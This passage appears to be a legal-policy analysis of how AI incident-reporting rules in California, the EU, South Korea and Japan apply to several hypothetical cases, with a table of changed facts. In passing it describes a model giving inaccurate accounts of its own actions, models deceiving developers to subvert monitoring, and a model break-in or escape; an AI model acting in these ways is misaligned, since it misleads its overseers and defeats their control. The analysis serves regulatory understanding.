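California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident from 2027. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring,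 but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own actions might count as deception, but not if they came up in tests that looked for deception. OpenAI would also have to conclude that they increased the risk of a catastrophe. Case 1 is therefore probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53, although the statute separately provides for confidential reports on the internal use of frontier models, which might mention such a finding. Case 5 is not one either, because nobody has been hurt and the model helped its user without deceiving its developer. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply to case 5, since it covers only critical safety incidents.

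### What the Korean and Japanese drafts would change

Under MSIT's 2026 draft notice, the dispute would be over what counts as an incident instead of over "results". The cancelled release would not count, because no risk became real. The break-in might, if it infringed the victim's property or privacy rights, and it would then have to be reported to MSIT within 24 hours. The sexualised images are even more likely to count, although the developer could argue that the model had not malfunctioned and that a user's request was not "a similar cause".

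The stolen weights and biological weapon cases probably fall outside the draft, because in both the danger comes from a person who wants to misuse the model and the harm has not happened yet. A developer would have to report a chatbot that exposed one customer's private messages sooner than one that had taught someone to make a weapon.

Japan's outline of November 2026 would come closer to the opposite result. It would cover a "concrete risk" of serious harm, and a known user with detailed instructions for a biological weapon clearly poses one. Stolen weights might also qualify if the developer had reason to think the thief would use them. GPT-6.1 Astra probably would not, because the outline applies to services and OpenAI never offered the model as one. The messages on a website would be hard to describe as a risk of serious harm, at least until the agents used them to plan something worse.

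### When the facts are different

Each of the three changes below affects only one jurisdiction.

| Change | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer never released the model in the EU | Cases 4, 5 and 6: not required on the usual reading. Case 2: arguable, even for a signatory | No change | No change |
| The model used less than 10^26 FLOP but more than 10^25 | No change | Not required in any case | No change |
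| The developer did not sign the Code | Cases 2 and 4: arguable. Cases 1, 3 and 5: not required. Case 6: required, with no deadline in days | No change | No change |

#### A model that never reached the EU

Article 55 binds providers of models on the EU market. If a developer sold a model only in the United States and someone stole its weights, the developer would not normally have to report to the AI Office, even if the thief then attacked a hospital in Lyon. The break-in is the exception, because the Commission says an escape that affects the EU market is enough for Article 55 to apply.

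Apollo Research's argument about output used in the EU could bring other cases back under the Act. But it relies on Article 2(1)(c), which concerns AI systems, while the duty to report under Article 55 falls on providers of models. A developer could accept that the Act covers its internal system in some respects and still deny that it has to report serious incidents.

#### A model below the Korean threshold

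A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is at nine times the EU's threshold but just below South Korea's, so all six Korean answers become "not required", however dangerous the model is. MSIT would also struggle to check a claim that a model stayed just under the limit. The EU has a similar problem at its threshold. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify compute use and test results.

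The EU's presumption of systemic risk also doesn't apply below 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk. It notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that decision. A small model that runs capable agents could therefore become subject to incident reporting in the EU once designated, while South Korea's criteria don't allow for such a designation.

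#### A developer that did not sign the Code

A provider that hasn't signed the Code has no five-day deadline for reporting break-ins and stolen weights, and doesn't have to submit Model Reports. It could leave the cancelled model, the messages and the blocked user unreported without breaking any reporting rule.

Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Meta has not signed the Code, so whether it had to report anything depends on Article 3(49) alone. Independent testers may have no duty under Article 55, since they do not place the models they test on the market. If a tester notices a break-in and the developer does not, the AI Office will hear of it promptly only if the tester chooses to tell someone.

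Not having signed the safety and security chapter matters less for sexualised images, because a non-signatory would still have to report them "without undue delay". xAI could not rely on being a non-signatory in the case of Grok, since Soares lists X as a signatory of the chapter.
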